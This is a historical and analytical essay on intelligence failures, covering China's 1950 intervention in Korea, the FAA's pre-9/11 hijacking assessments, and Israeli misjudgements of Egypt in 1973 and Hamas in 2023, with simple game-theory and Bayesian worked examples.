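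A simplified version of his model shows when the second consideration wins. Count backing down as worth 0 and stopping the Americans as worth *V*. Let *S* be the value to China of a war that begins with surprise and *P* the value of a war against a prepared enemy, so that *S* is larger than *P*. The Americans stop with probability *d* if China displays its preparations and *h* if it hides them. The expected payoffs are

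display: *dV* + (1 − *d*)*P*

hide: *hV* + (1 − *h*)*S*

Hiding is better when

(1 − *d*)(*S* − *P*) > (*d* − *h*)(*V* − *S*)

The left side is the chance that war comes even after an open display, multiplied by what surprise adds to that war. The right side is how much the display raises the chance of stopping the Americans, multiplied by how much better stopping them would be than a surprise war. If *V* is 10, *S* is 4, *P* is 1 and *h* is 0.1, the two sides are equal at *d* = 0.4. A resolved China would therefore hide its army if it thought an open display had less than a 40% chance of working, even though it would much rather not fight at all.

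In Slantchev's full model, an actor who hides his strength must also ask for less, as a weak one would. China's apparent willingness to let South Korean troops cross the 38th parallel fits this, though it would also fit a government that was unsure of itself.

If a China that intended to fight might hide its preparations, seeing none is much weaker evidence that it is bluffing. Suppose the Americans had begun with a 30% probability that China would fight, and that a bluffing China would never prepare openly. If a China that intended to fight would always prepare openly, seeing no open preparation would reduce the probability to zero. If it would hide its preparations four times in five, the probability would fall only to about 26%.

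Deception has a limit, because the target can prepare as a precaution. Let *k* be the cost of extra mobilization, on a scale where everything in dispute is worth 1. Mobilizing lowers a strong opponent's chance of winning by *b*ₛ and a weak one's by a smaller amount, *b*𝓌. A target that gives probability *q* to facing a strong opponent should mobilize when

*q* > (*k* − *b*𝓌)/(*b*ₛ − *b*𝓌)

With *k* at 0.25, *b*𝓌 at 0.1 and *b*ₛ at 0.4, the threshold is 50%. If being caught unprepared is more dangerous, so that *b*ₛ is 0.6, the threshold drops to 30%. Slantchev concludes that strong actors feign weakness less often as the advantage of surprise grows, because a target with more to lose will arm itself on a weaker suspicion. This assumes that the target knows how much a surprise could hurt it, which MacArthur did not. In mid-October he had assured Truman that if the Chinese tried to intervene,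 "there would be the greatest slaughter" of Chinese forces.

### What a private message can convey

Zhou's message to Panikkar was what game theorists call *cheap talk*, a statement that a government can make without losing anything and that does not change anyone's options. If a government that is bluffing would gain by making the same statement as one that is willing to fight, the listener cannot use the statement to tell which it is facing.

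Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a state that doesn't intend to fight often has a reason not to bluff. He gives the analogy of a job applicant tempted to exaggerate his flying experience. The applicant will lie if it only gets him a better salary, but he may not if it would put him at the controls of a plane. Similarly, a threatened state can arm, find allies or strike first, as well as yield or refuse, and a government that doesn't want a fight may not want to provoke those responses.

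His main historical example is a private exchange in 1876. Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary, and Germany delicately replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality. No public heard the reply and Germany spent nothing on it, but Germany risked pushing Russia into an alliance with France. Russia afterwards expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary.

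Trager also gives a numerical example. The target initially thinks there is a 14% chance that the other state would fight over the issue. In equilibrium, that state makes a threat 46% of the time. A threat raises the target's estimate to 31%, and the absence of one lowers it to zero. A state that would fight is about 2.7 times as likely to make the threat as one that would not, so the threat is useful evidence. But more than two-thirds of the states that make it would not fight if the target stood firm without preparing.

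The mechanism stops working if making a threat carries too little risk, because every bluffer then makes one. It can also fail if the target is very likely to resist, because a state willing to fight may then keep quiet to catch the target unprepared. The two can end up in a war that a clear warning would have prevented.

In 1950, a Chinese government that did not intend to fight had some reason not to provoke the world's strongest air force, so Zhou's warning deserved more weight than a remark that carried no risk. How much more depends on whether Chinese leaders expected a threat to bring American reinforcements or air attacks on Manchuria. Trager's figures are only illustrative, so they cannot be used to settle that. Anyone who applied a likelihood ratio like his to an initial 14% chance that China would fight would still have thought that China was probably bluffing.

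### Whether China had already decided

Historians disagree about what China intended and whether its threat was credible. Slantchev cites Richard Ned Lebow among those who hold that China made a credible threat and the US administration mistakenly dismissed it. He cites Chen's *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994) for the opposite view, that the Chinese were eager to fight. Slantchev rejects both views and calls it "highly dubious" that China preferred war to deterring the Americans.

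The two sides of the dispute explain the secrecy differently. If Chinese leaders wanted the war, *S* was larger than *V*, and they had no reason to reveal anything that might prevent it. If they wanted to deter the United States, they hid their army because they thought displaying it was unlikely to work. Slantchev accepts that by the time Mao resolved to intervene, China may have been unable to deter the United States without open Soviet support. In that case *d* was no higher than *h*, and China lost nothing by hiding its army.

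There is evidence that Mao hesitated. On 13 October, the day after the American estimate, Mao reported in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (1950) that he and other members of the Politburo, the party's leading committee, had discussed the question again and agreed that sending the army would be advantageous. They were now prepared to go ahead without Soviet air support. They may have only just decided, or they may have been confirming an earlier decision after a setback.

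If China's leaders were still undecided on 3 October, Zhou was neither bluffing nor announcing a settled plan, and the American advance helped persuade them to intervene. The Politburo knew that American troops were moving north across the parallel when it agreed to send the army.

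## Hijackers who were expected to negotiate, 1999–2001

In 1950, American analysts knew that China could intervene in Korea but doubted that it had a good enough reason. In 1999, analysts elsewhere in the US government made a similar judgement about al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's organisation.

In early August 1999, analysts in the intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, wrote a paper on the danger that Osama bin Laden would hijack an airliner. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, one of the paper's scenarios was a "suicide hijacking operation". The analysts thought this unlikely because it gave no "opportunity for dialogue" about freeing Omar Abdel Rahman and other extremists, and they called it "an option of last resort". Rahman, an Egyptian cleric known as the Blind Sheikh,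 was serving a life sentence in the United States for his part in a plot to bomb New York landmarks.

Two years later, 19 al Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. The hijackers did not try to negotiate with any government.

### The premise that failed

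The FAA's argument needs five premises:

1. Bin Laden wanted Rahman and other prisoners freed.
2. If he hijacked an airliner, it would be for that purpose.
3. Freeing prisoners takes live hostages and time to negotiate.
4. A suicide hijacking provides neither.
5. Bin Laden would see this and act on it.

He may well have wanted Rahman freed, and he could certainly see that nobody would exchange prisoners for dead hostages. The mistake was to assume that he would use a plane to seek an exchange. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, al Qaeda's leaders decided some time in the late 1990s to use airliners as weapons instead of bargaining tools. The plant manager's argument has the same weakness, because it holds only if the operator has no other aim that the harm would serve.

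Calling suicide a "last resort" also assumed that al Qaeda would be reluctant to sacrifice its own members. But its suicide bombers had attacked the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania a year earlier. A group with volunteers who want to die may prefer a suicide attack to other options.

A group that wants dialogue can still kill first and expect the government to change its policy afterwards, which is how Robert Pape says suicide campaigns work. The 9/11 Commission notes that analysts could have helped explain what kind of dialogue al Qaeda wanted, and that the CIA wrote no assessments of possible hijacking scenarios.

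The FAA later nearly corrected itself. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Report* (2004) quotes an April 2000 circular in which the agency told airlines and airports that hijackers who wanted prisoners released would probably seize a US airliner abroad, because inside the United States they would have less support and would need to refuel on the way to a friendly country. In spring 2001, the FAA added in briefings for airports that a domestic hijacking "would probably be preferable" if the hijacker instead wanted to kill himself in a "spectacular explosion".

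The FAA knew that a different motive would reverse its conclusion about where a hijacking would happen, but it saw no reason to think any hijackers had that motive. In a presentation to airlines and airports at about the same time, it mentioned suicide hijacking and added, "fortunately, we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction". That claim was too strong, because the FAA had information that associates of bin Laden had been interested in using an aircraft as a weapon. However, the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the agency had credible intelligence of an actual plot.

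### Where the assumed goal came from

Earlier hijackers had often wanted prisoners released. In July 1968, three members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine took an El Al airliner to Algeria, and Israel eventually agreed to release 16 Arab prisoners in exchange for the last 12 hostages. *9/11 Families United to Bankrupt Terrorism* (2014), a chronology by Motley Rice, a law firm that represents victims' families, calls this the first terrorist hijacking whose political demands were met and reports that many more hijackings followed. Jane Garvey, who ran the FAA from 1997 to 2002, told the 9/11 Commission that before the attacks the agency had worried about hijackers who wanted transport or who held passengers hostage for political ends.

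The CIA's *Planning by Usama Bin Ladin to Hijack U.S. Airplane* (1998) went to the White House, the FAA and other agencies on 3 December 1998, with a warning that the intelligence had not been finally evaluated. The next day, President Clinton's daily intelligence briefing said that bin Laden was involved in planning a hijacking to free Rahman and other prisoners.

The analysts therefore had some evidence of a real plan with a definite purpose, but none that it was al Qaeda's only plan. Four months after they wrote their paper, five Islamist extremists hijacked Indian Airlines Flight 814 and had it flown to Kandahar, Afghanistan, to get fellow extremists out of prison. The hijacking must have made the FAA's view look even more convincing.

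### Why crews cooperated

Airline crews learned to deal with hijackers from a doctrine called the Common Strategy. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The Four Flights*, the FAA developed it with the airlines and the FBI in the early 1980s, based on past hijackings. Crews learned not to try to overpower hijackers or negotiate with them. They were to land as soon as possible, stay in touch with the authorities and stall, giving the hijackers what they wanted if necessary. The strategy was based on the assumption that hijackers make negotiable demands, usually for asylum or the release of prisoners, and that "suicide wasn't in the game plan".

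Recorded hijackings that lasted longer were more likely to end peacefully. Delay may have calmed the hijackers, but the same pattern could appear even if delay had no effect, because hijackers who want to talk will keep a hijacking going, while those who want to kill may do it early. On either explanation, a crew facing hijackers who wanted to talk had good reason to be patient.

A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the hijackers mean to crash the plane, in which case cooperating means certain death. Let *c* be a passenger's chance of dying if everyone cooperates with hijackers who only want to bargain, and *s* the chance of dying if the people on board fight, whatever the hijackers want. Fighting is then safer when

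*p* > (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

With made-up values of 2% for *c* and 50% for *s*, the threshold is 49%. If *p* is 0.5%, cooperating carries about a 2.5% risk of death and fighting carries 50%. Cooperating was clearly right for the hijackings that the strategy was based on.

The same view of attackers shaped the rest of the security system. To stop bombs in luggage, airlines checked that a passenger had boarded before they loaded his bag, which could stop only a bomber who wanted to live. On 11 September the airlines' prescreening picked out 10 of the 19 hijackers for extra attention, but the extra attention affected only their checked bags, and they carried their knives on board.

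Once in the air, the hijackers at first behaved like traditional ones, so the crews had no reason yet to depart from their training. The hijackers threatened passengers with bombs and moved them to the back, and on some flights they pretended to be returning to an airport. The 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes* reports that air traffic controllers overheard a hijacker on American Airlines Flight 11 telling passengers that everything would be okay if they stayed quiet.

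### Terrorism for an audience

Respected analysts had long believed that terrorists would rather bargain than kill in large numbers. Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, summed up this view in 1975: "Terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead."

Jenkins (1975) argued in *Will terrorists go nuclear?*, his testimony to a committee of the California State Assembly, that terrorist groups are usually small and weak, and use shocking violence to make people exaggerate their strength and the importance of their cause. They aim the violence at the people watching, and hostages are useful because they prolong the drama. Jenkins (1976) argued in *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* that mass casualties would not serve the terrorists' goals and might alienate the population. He therefore expected nuclear hoaxes and minor incidents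 much sooner than a nuclear explosion.

The record of the groups active at the time supported Jenkins's view. Miller points out in *Catastrophe Update* that the IRA, the Basque group ETA, Italy's Red Brigades, Germany's Red Army Faction and the Palestinian groups had not killed in large numbers. Jenkins also knew that this could change, and his conclusions in *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (1977) included the possibility that new kinds of adversaries would appear who were more likely to take nuclear action.

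In December 1985, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he still thought large-scale killing would not advance a political agenda. The evidence for this view had already weakened that June, when a bomb on an Air India flight killed 329 people. Later bombings killed 115 people on a Korean Air flight in 1987 and 270 in the attack on Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988.

Bruce Hoffman, who had worked under Jenkins at RAND, challenged the maxim in the 1990s by arguing that groups with religious aims were more willing to kill in large numbers. By 2006 Jenkins had revised it, and held that many terrorists now wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. His original reasoning was sound for a group that needs the sympathy of the public it attacks. Al Qaeda did not need Americans' sympathy, and the kind of massacre that Jenkins thought would put supporters off might impress the people it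 hoped to recruit.

### Which past attackers to count

The FAA took the airline bombings very seriously, and until 2001 it worried more about bombs than about hijackings. It accepted that bombers might want to kill everyone on a plane, but it expected hijackers to negotiate. Its analysts had sorted attacks by method and, perhaps without noticing, assumed a different motive for each.

Statisticians call the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate a probability a *reference class*. The choice of class can decide the answer. A crude formula called the rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time as

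(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

where it has happened *k* times in *n* cases. Suppose that an analyst counts 200 terrorist hijackings, none of which ended in a deliberate crash. The formula gives the next one a chance of about 0.5% of ending that way. Suppose instead that he counts attacks linked to bin Laden. By 1997, US intelligence had tied his organisation to the bombing of a hotel in Yemen in 1992 and the shooting down of American helicopters in Somalia in 1993, and the embassy bombings followed in 1998. None of the three involved bargaining over hostages. The formula now gives an 80% chance that his next attack will not involve it either.

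Neither figure is right. Three attacks are a very small sample, and a group that usually plants bombs might still hijack a plane to take hostages. But since defensible sets of cases could give either 0.5% or 80%, analysts had no good reason to be confident that a suicide hijacking would be out of character.

The FAA considered suicide hijacking unlikely partly because it was unprecedented, but men had deliberately crashed airliners before. In a 1964 case listed in the Motley Rice chronology, a gunman shot both pilots and the plane crashed. Analysts of terrorism could reasonably leave out a lone suicidal man, since his actions reveal little about what an organisation would do. They had less reason to leave out an Algerian group's hijacking of an Air France plane in 1994. The 9/11 Commission judges that those hijackers most likely intended to blow up the plane over Paris, and possibly to crash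 it into the Eiffel Tower. Their intention remains uncertain because French commandos stormed the plane in Marseille, but the case was at least a warning that hijackers might have aims other than bargaining over hostages.

A National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, provided better evidence about motive in July 1995. It concluded that the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 had meant to kill a lot of people rather than achieve a more traditional political goal. It also predicted attacks inside the United States and listed civil aviation, Wall Street, the White House and the Capitol among the vulnerable points. Also in 1995, an associate of Ramzi Yousef, the organizer of the 1993 bombing, told the Philippine authorities that he and Yousef had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters.

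Another government report, from September 1999, reached a very different view from the FAA's. According to CBS News' *'99 Report Warned Of Suicide Hijacking*, it described several ways al Qaeda might retaliate for the American air strike on its camps in Afghanistan the year before. In one, suicide bombers would crash an aircraft full of explosives into the Pentagon, CIA headquarters or the White House. About a month earlier, the FAA had assumed that bin Laden wanted prisoners freed, and had dismissed a suicide hijacking. The September report did not forecast the attack, but it identified the right scenario without secret knowledge of the plot, by starting from another plausible motive, revenge.

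### What was visible at the time

These warnings are easier to pick out now than they were at the time. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, and probably hundreds of thousands. The FAA's intelligence unit received nearly 200 pieces of threat information a day. Between 1 April and 10 September 2001, it wrote 105 daily summaries for the agency's leaders. The 9/11 Commission found that 52 of them mentioned bin Laden or al Qaeda. Of those 52, only five mentioned hijacking, and two mentioned suicide operations, but not as a threat to aviation.

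In August and September 1998, American agencies also heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, and that someone might fly an aircraft full of explosives into a US city. They could not corroborate either report. Anyone who now counts these reports as signals should also count the thousands of others that seemed as credible and came to nothing.

The 9/11 Commission also raised the problem of hindsight in its own work. It quoted the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, and asked whether the insights that seemed obvious in 2004 would have meant much to people before the attacks. Even Clarke, in a note of 4 September 2001 that complained about inaction, asked his superiors to imagine an attack that killed hundreds of Americans rather than thousands.

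People can also be wrongly excused in hindsight. AVweb's *…Operational Mayhem* reports that an FAA spokesperson later said suicide hijackers "weren't contemplated" before the attacks, but the August 1999 paper shows that they were.

Nobody worked out what evidence would distinguish a suicide hijacking from one meant for bargaining, and then looked for it. That is a fairer criticism than blaming the FAA for calling a suicide hijacking unlikely, since an event given a 2% chance will sometimes happen. Hijackers who want to hit a building need their own pilot, because an airline captain is unlikely to do it for them, whereas hijackers who want to bargain can leave the flying to the airline's pilots. The Commission concluded that an analysis from the enemy's side would soon have identified this constraint and shown that suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets were a sign to watch for.

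Finding a member of the plot in flight training would have been strong evidence of a suicide attack. Suppose analysts know of a hijacking plot and give it a 1% chance of being a suicide attack. Suppose also that they would find a member in flight training in 90% of suicide plots but only 3% of bargaining plots. The likelihood ratio is 30, so this discovery raises the probability of a suicide attack from 1% to about 23%.

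In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo about possible extremists at flight schools, which the FAA did not see until well after the attacks. In August, immigration officers arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's leaders received a briefing on him titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", and the FAA also knew of the arrest. The news did not change anyone's warnings. No one can say whether these two reports would have been enough to stop the plot, but they would have meant more to people who already knew why flight training mattered.

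### United 93

Passengers began to suspect before any agency did that the hijackers didn't intend to negotiate. On United Airlines Flight 175, Peter Hanson told his father by phone at 9:00 that the plane was making jerky movements and that he didn't think the pilot was flying it. He thought the hijackers meant to fly into a building, perhaps in Chicago. Another passenger said that people were thinking about storming the cockpit. The plane hit the South Tower at 9:03.

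The passengers on United 93 had more time, because their plane had left late and the hijackers did not attack until 9:28. They also had telephones, and the 9/11 Commission records that at 9:46 a passenger left her sister a message saying that terrorists had already flown planes into the World Trade Center and seemed likely to take this one down too. At 9:50 a flight attendant called her husband, who was watching the news and confirmed that two planes had hit the towers. She told him the passengers were discussing how to overpower the hijackers and preparing hot water to throw at them.

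They were now judging their hijackers by that morning's hijackings instead of those of earlier decades. Even someone who had boarded with the 0.5% estimate should have abandoned it. If news of the two crashes was 1,000 times as likely to reach him on a plane whose hijackers also intended to crash it as on one whose hijackers did not, the probability that they intended a crash rose to about 83%. That is well above the 49% at which fighting became safer in the earlier example, and the 49% threshold doesn't account for people on the ground.

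The passengers attacked at 9:57. The hijacker flying the plane, Ziad Jarrah, rolled it from side to side and then pitched its nose up and down to knock them off balance, but they continued the attack. At 10:03 the hijackers crashed the plane into an empty field at Shanksville, Pennsylvania, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

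## Israel's estimates of Egypt in 1973 and Hamas in 2023

Unlike the FAA's analysts, who had to guess what al Qaeda might be planning, Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack of 7 October 2023. Most of the senior officers who discussed it did not think Hamas was about to carry it out. In 1973, Israeli intelligence had watched the Egyptian and Syrian armies gather on Israel's front lines and had judged war unlikely. Both times the evidence was good, but analysts explained it away because they thought they knew what the other side wanted.

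### The Concept

In the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria, and both countries wanted their land back. By the early 1970s Israeli military intelligence had a settled view of when they would fight for it, which Israelis still call the Concept:

1. Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike Israel's airfields and cripple its air force.
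2. Syria would not attack without Egypt.

If both statements were true, analysts mainly had to watch Egypt's arms deliveries, and until the right weapons arrived, troop movements on either front had to have some purpose other than war.

Israel had excellent evidence for the first statement. Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Gamal Abdel Nasser, was secretly passing Israel documents showing that Egypt's leaders believed it themselves. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his commanders that they would fight with the weapons they had, and dismissed the war minister, who objected. Israeli analysts kept applying the Concept for another year, although Sadat had changed the policy it described.

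*Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) describes the Concept slightly differently, as a belief that Egypt would need at least a decade to acquire the means for war. In both versions, analysts inferred Egypt's intentions from an estimate of its capability.

### What Sadat could gain without winning

Sadat wanted to end a diplomatic deadlock that suited Israel and to make the United States take an interest in a settlement. He did not expect to defeat Israel or retake all of Sinai by force. In his memoirs, *In Search of Identity* (1978), he wrote that he used to tell Nasser that recapturing and holding even four inches of Sinai would change the whole situation.

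The military plan matched this aim. Egyptian troops would cross the Suez Canal, take a strip roughly ten kilometres deep and stay there, protected by anti-aircraft missiles on Egypt's side of the canal. Egypt would not need to bomb Israel's airfields as long as its troops stayed within the missiles' range.

Let *G* be the value to Egypt of serious talks about Sinai, *L* the cost of a war that it loses on the battlefield, and *r* the chance that a war brings about the talks. Attacking is better than waiting when

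*rG* > *L*

Suppose *G* is 10 and *L* is 3. An observer who thinks Egypt can get its reward only through military victory will use the chance of victory for *r*. If that chance is 5%, Egypt loses 2.5 on average by attacking, so an attack looks irrational. But if even a failed offensive might frighten the superpowers into mediating, *r* could be 50%, and Egypt would gain 2 on average from the same attack.

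By the ceasefire, Israeli forces had crossed to the west bank of the canal and surrounded an Egyptian army. The United States still mediated, and Israel agreed to return all of Sinai in the 1979 peace treaty. Sadat could not have known that the war would turn out so well for Egypt, but he had never needed to win it to achieve his aim.

### The alert of spring 1973

In April 1973, Marwan and other sources warned that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought this very unlikely. David Elazar, the chief of staff, was less sure. He ordered an alert code-named Blue-White, which involved calling up some reservists and speeding up the formation of new units. The alert lasted until August without an attack, which made Zeira look like the better judge.

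Sadat claimed in his memoirs that this was his doing. He wrote that someone later asked Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, why he had not mobilized in October. Dayan supposedly answered that Sadat had already made him mobilize twice, at a cost of $10 million each time, so he had not taken the third time seriously. The story flatters Sadat, and Israeli histories describe one long alert rather than two mobilizations.

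Historians disagree about whether Sadat was bluffing in May or had planned to attack and then postponed it. If he was bluffing, the Israelis had some reason to discount the next preparations. If he had only postponed the attack, Elazar had been right that Egypt planned one, though wrong about the date, and the quiet summer gave the Israelis no reason to feel safer.

### Explaining the signs of October

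Egypt announced a large exercise for the first week of October 1973, which seemed to explain the troops at the canal. It held exercises every autumn, and by most accounts it had already called up and released reservists some twenty times that year. Syria's build-up on the Golan Heights followed an air battle on 13 September in which Israeli pilots shot down about a dozen Syrian planes, so analysts supposed that Syria feared another attack or was preparing a small reprisal.

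A junior intelligence officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, disagreed. Jones and Pinfold note that in the days before the war he submitted two reports arguing that the Egyptian exercise disguised an all-out assault. His reports had no effect on the national estimate.

The exercise could not explain why the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria on 4 October. Analysts considered a quarrel between the Soviets and their allies, or a Soviet fear that Israel would strike first. On 5 October, military intelligence described the Egyptian deployment in detail and acknowledged that it looked offensive, but still rated war as improbable because it believed Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed. The analysts used the Concept to dismiss evidence that could have shown it was out of date.

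The silence of special listening devices in Egypt may also have falsely reassured Elazar and Dayan. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph argues in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) that they believed the devices were working and had picked up no sign of war, when Zeira had not activated them in time.

That night Marwan told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m. on 6 October, a few hours after Israel began to mobilize. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, severely criticized the Concept, and Zeira and Elazar lost their posts.

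### A Hamas that wanted calm

Hamas, a Palestinian Islamist group, took control of the Gaza Strip in 2007. On the morning of 7 October 2023 its fighters broke through the border in dozens of places. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

The Israeli military published a summary of its inquiry in February 2025. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* reports that the central error was assuming Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war". Officers thought it cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting. According to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy*, they considered Hamas "pragmatic" and believed that fighting in May 2021 had deterred it and that better living conditions would reduce its motivation for war.

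Hamas's behaviour seemed to fit Israel's estimate. It stayed out of several rounds of fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, and it bargained with Israel. Sada El-Balad's *ليلة العمى* ("Night of Blindness"), an Arabic account of an investigation by the Israeli journalist Avi Issacharoff, describes understandings that the two sides reached through Egypt and Qatar on 29 September 2023. These understandings ended a wave of violent protests at the border fence, and Israel agreed to expand the fishing zone and let in workers from Gaza.

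Hamas might also have done each of these things if it was preparing to attack. When Israel fought Islamic Jihad, it deliberately left Hamas alone, so Hamas lost some prestige by staying out but very little else. Officers later concluded that the protests had been cover for placing explosives along the fence.

Jones and Pinfold think the belief lasted because government policy depended on it. In their account, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to contain Hamas rather than remove it, partly because Hamas's rule in Gaza stood in the way of a Palestinian state, and the intelligence agencies deferred to his priorities. Netanyahu denies that he had such a strategy. But the officers seem to have readily shared the belief. In 2019 Herzi Halevi, who then commanded the southern front and was chief of staff in 2023, said that Hamas was moving towards an arrangement and calm.

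### Jericho Wall

"Jericho Wall" was the Israeli name for a Hamas plan to overrun the army division around Gaza and attack the towns and bases near it. *La comisión estatal que Israel reclama ya se hizo en 1973*, an opinion column in Diario Las Américas, describes a version of about 40 pages. Rockets and drones would destroy the cameras and automatic guns on the fence, and fighters would then cross by paraglider and through 60 breaches. The Gaza Division read the plan and called it a "compass", meaning an ambition that Hamas could not yet carry out.

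Published accounts give different dates for when Israel obtained the plan. Jones and Pinfold say almost a year before the attack, but the headline of the New York Times article they cite has "more than a year". Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* gives 2018 for a conceptual version and May 2022 for a detailed one. Felesteen's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, relaying a July 2026 report by the Israeli broadcaster Kan, traces the first intelligence about such a plan to 2016 and 2017, with a revision in 2019. Most of the disagreement arises because the accounts date different versions of the plan. Israel had the outline by 2018 and the operational plan by May 2022, about 17 months before the attack.

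The senior officers who discussed the document in 2022 did not know about the earlier dates and thought the plan was new. Any armed group might draft an ambitious plan and forget it, but a group that is still revising the same plan after five years is probably serious about it. Ynet's sources say commanders might have asked for more troops on the border if they had known the plan's history.

Most of the senior officers treated the plan as a guide to the forces Hamas wanted to build. Jones and Pinfold recount that soldiers watching the border cameras, most of them young women, reported through the summer of 2023 that Hamas fighters were practising on mock-ups of tanks and border posts. Career intelligence officers similarly decided that the exercises were meant to keep up the fighters' skills and morale.

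An analyst known publicly only as V., who worked in the signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, drew the opposite conclusion and argued that Hamas was rehearsing Jericho Wall. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes V.'s email to senior intelligence officers in late September or early October 2023: "It is no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel had replied to V.'s warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (JNS, 2026) reports that the chief of staff gave V. a certificate of appreciation three years later.

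A second review, by a committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman, reported in November 2025. According to Israel National News, it concluded that proper analysis of the intelligence the army already had could have led to an alert, and that the surprise was not due to a lack of intelligence. The six main causes it identified included a mistaken conception of Hamas and a failure to engage with Jericho Wall. The committee also found that the military had still not properly investigated how it handled the plan.

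### Feeding the observer's model

An opponent who works out what analysts believe about him can give them evidence for that belief. Jones and Pinfold think Hamas probably did this by saying things on the phone that it knew Israeli eavesdroppers expected to hear.

Bob (2026), in *Secret Hamas records given to 'Post' expose covert deception plan*, describes an internal Hamas document dated 13 September 2022. The document recommends calling up the group's elite fighters repeatedly, so that Israel would "lose the ability to identify the moment of the attack", and holding more routine drills near the border. Israeli military intelligence supplied it to a research institute, which gave it to the Jerusalem Post. Israeli intelligence officers look less negligent if a clever enemy deceived them, so independent confirmation would be useful. But the method in the document is the one Egypt used with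 its reservists.

Simple arithmetic shows why the method works. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 5,000 before any evidence comes in, and that fighters would certainly gather near the border on the night of an attack. If they otherwise gather for a drill about one night a year, seeing them gather raises the chance of an attack to nearly 7%. If they drill every week, it raises the chance to only about 0.14%. Weekly drills therefore make the evidence about fifty times weaker, even though the attackers hide nothing.

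People call the result false-alarm fatigue. Tiredness is part of the explanation, and observers also run out of money and credibility. But even an analyst who never tired would be right to give a weekly drill less weight than a yearly one. He would be wrong to conclude that the drills showed peaceful intentions, because they only made the next gathering of forces hard to interpret.

Some earlier alarms that seemed false may have been attacks that Hamas postponed. An Israeli military official told Goldenberg (2025), in *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7*, that Hamas had come close to attacking on three earlier occasions but had delayed for unknown reasons. Ynet reports at least two near-attacks, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023. An analyst who recorded a postponed attack as a false alarm would wrongly conclude that Hamas had not intended to attack.

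Hamas had acquired Israeli SIM cards for operations inside Israel. According to Sada El-Balad, the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, noticed a few of them being activated on 4 October, about 20 the next day, and more on the night of 6 October. Officers discounted the activations because Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking. As in 1973, an absence of warnings may also have misled them, because an important warning system had stopped working. Unit 8200 discovered the fault at about 11:22 pm, and it lasted until 5:30 in the morning, an hour before the attack.

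Observers can look for things that a drill would leave out. *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) lists among the signs of that night the movement of rocket and anti-tank units, and that Hamas's military chief, Mohammed Deif, had gone into an emergency shelter. A commander has little reason to take shelter during a drill. He might do so if he feared an Israeli strike, as the Soviet Union might have when it moved its families in 1973, but his taking shelter still has fewer possible explanations than fighters gathering near a fence.

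### Which evidence discriminates

Richards Heuer, who had worked for the CIA for decades, designed a method for this kind of problem and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In *analysis of competing hypotheses*, the analyst lists every reasonable explanation, then takes each piece of evidence in turn and judges how well it fits each one. He sets aside evidence that fits them all equally well, then tries to refute the explanations. He prefers the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour.

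The table applies the idea to Hamas, using made-up percentages. Heuer's method usually marks evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, but percentages show more clearly how much weight each item deserves.

| Evidence | If Hamas wanted calm | If it was preparing a large attack and hiding it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out of Israel's fights with Islamic Jihad | 80% | 80% | 1 |
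| Bargains for more work permits | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Trains near the border | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Rehearses the plan that Israel has obtained | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Adapts its artillery to hit cameras and posts on the border | 15% | 60% | 4 |
| Activates dozens of Israeli SIM cards overnight | 10% | 40% | 4 |

The first three items are not evidence either way, though an analyst looking for confirmation could count them as signs of calm. The other three ratios multiply to 48, which would raise a 2% chance of a large attack to about 49%.

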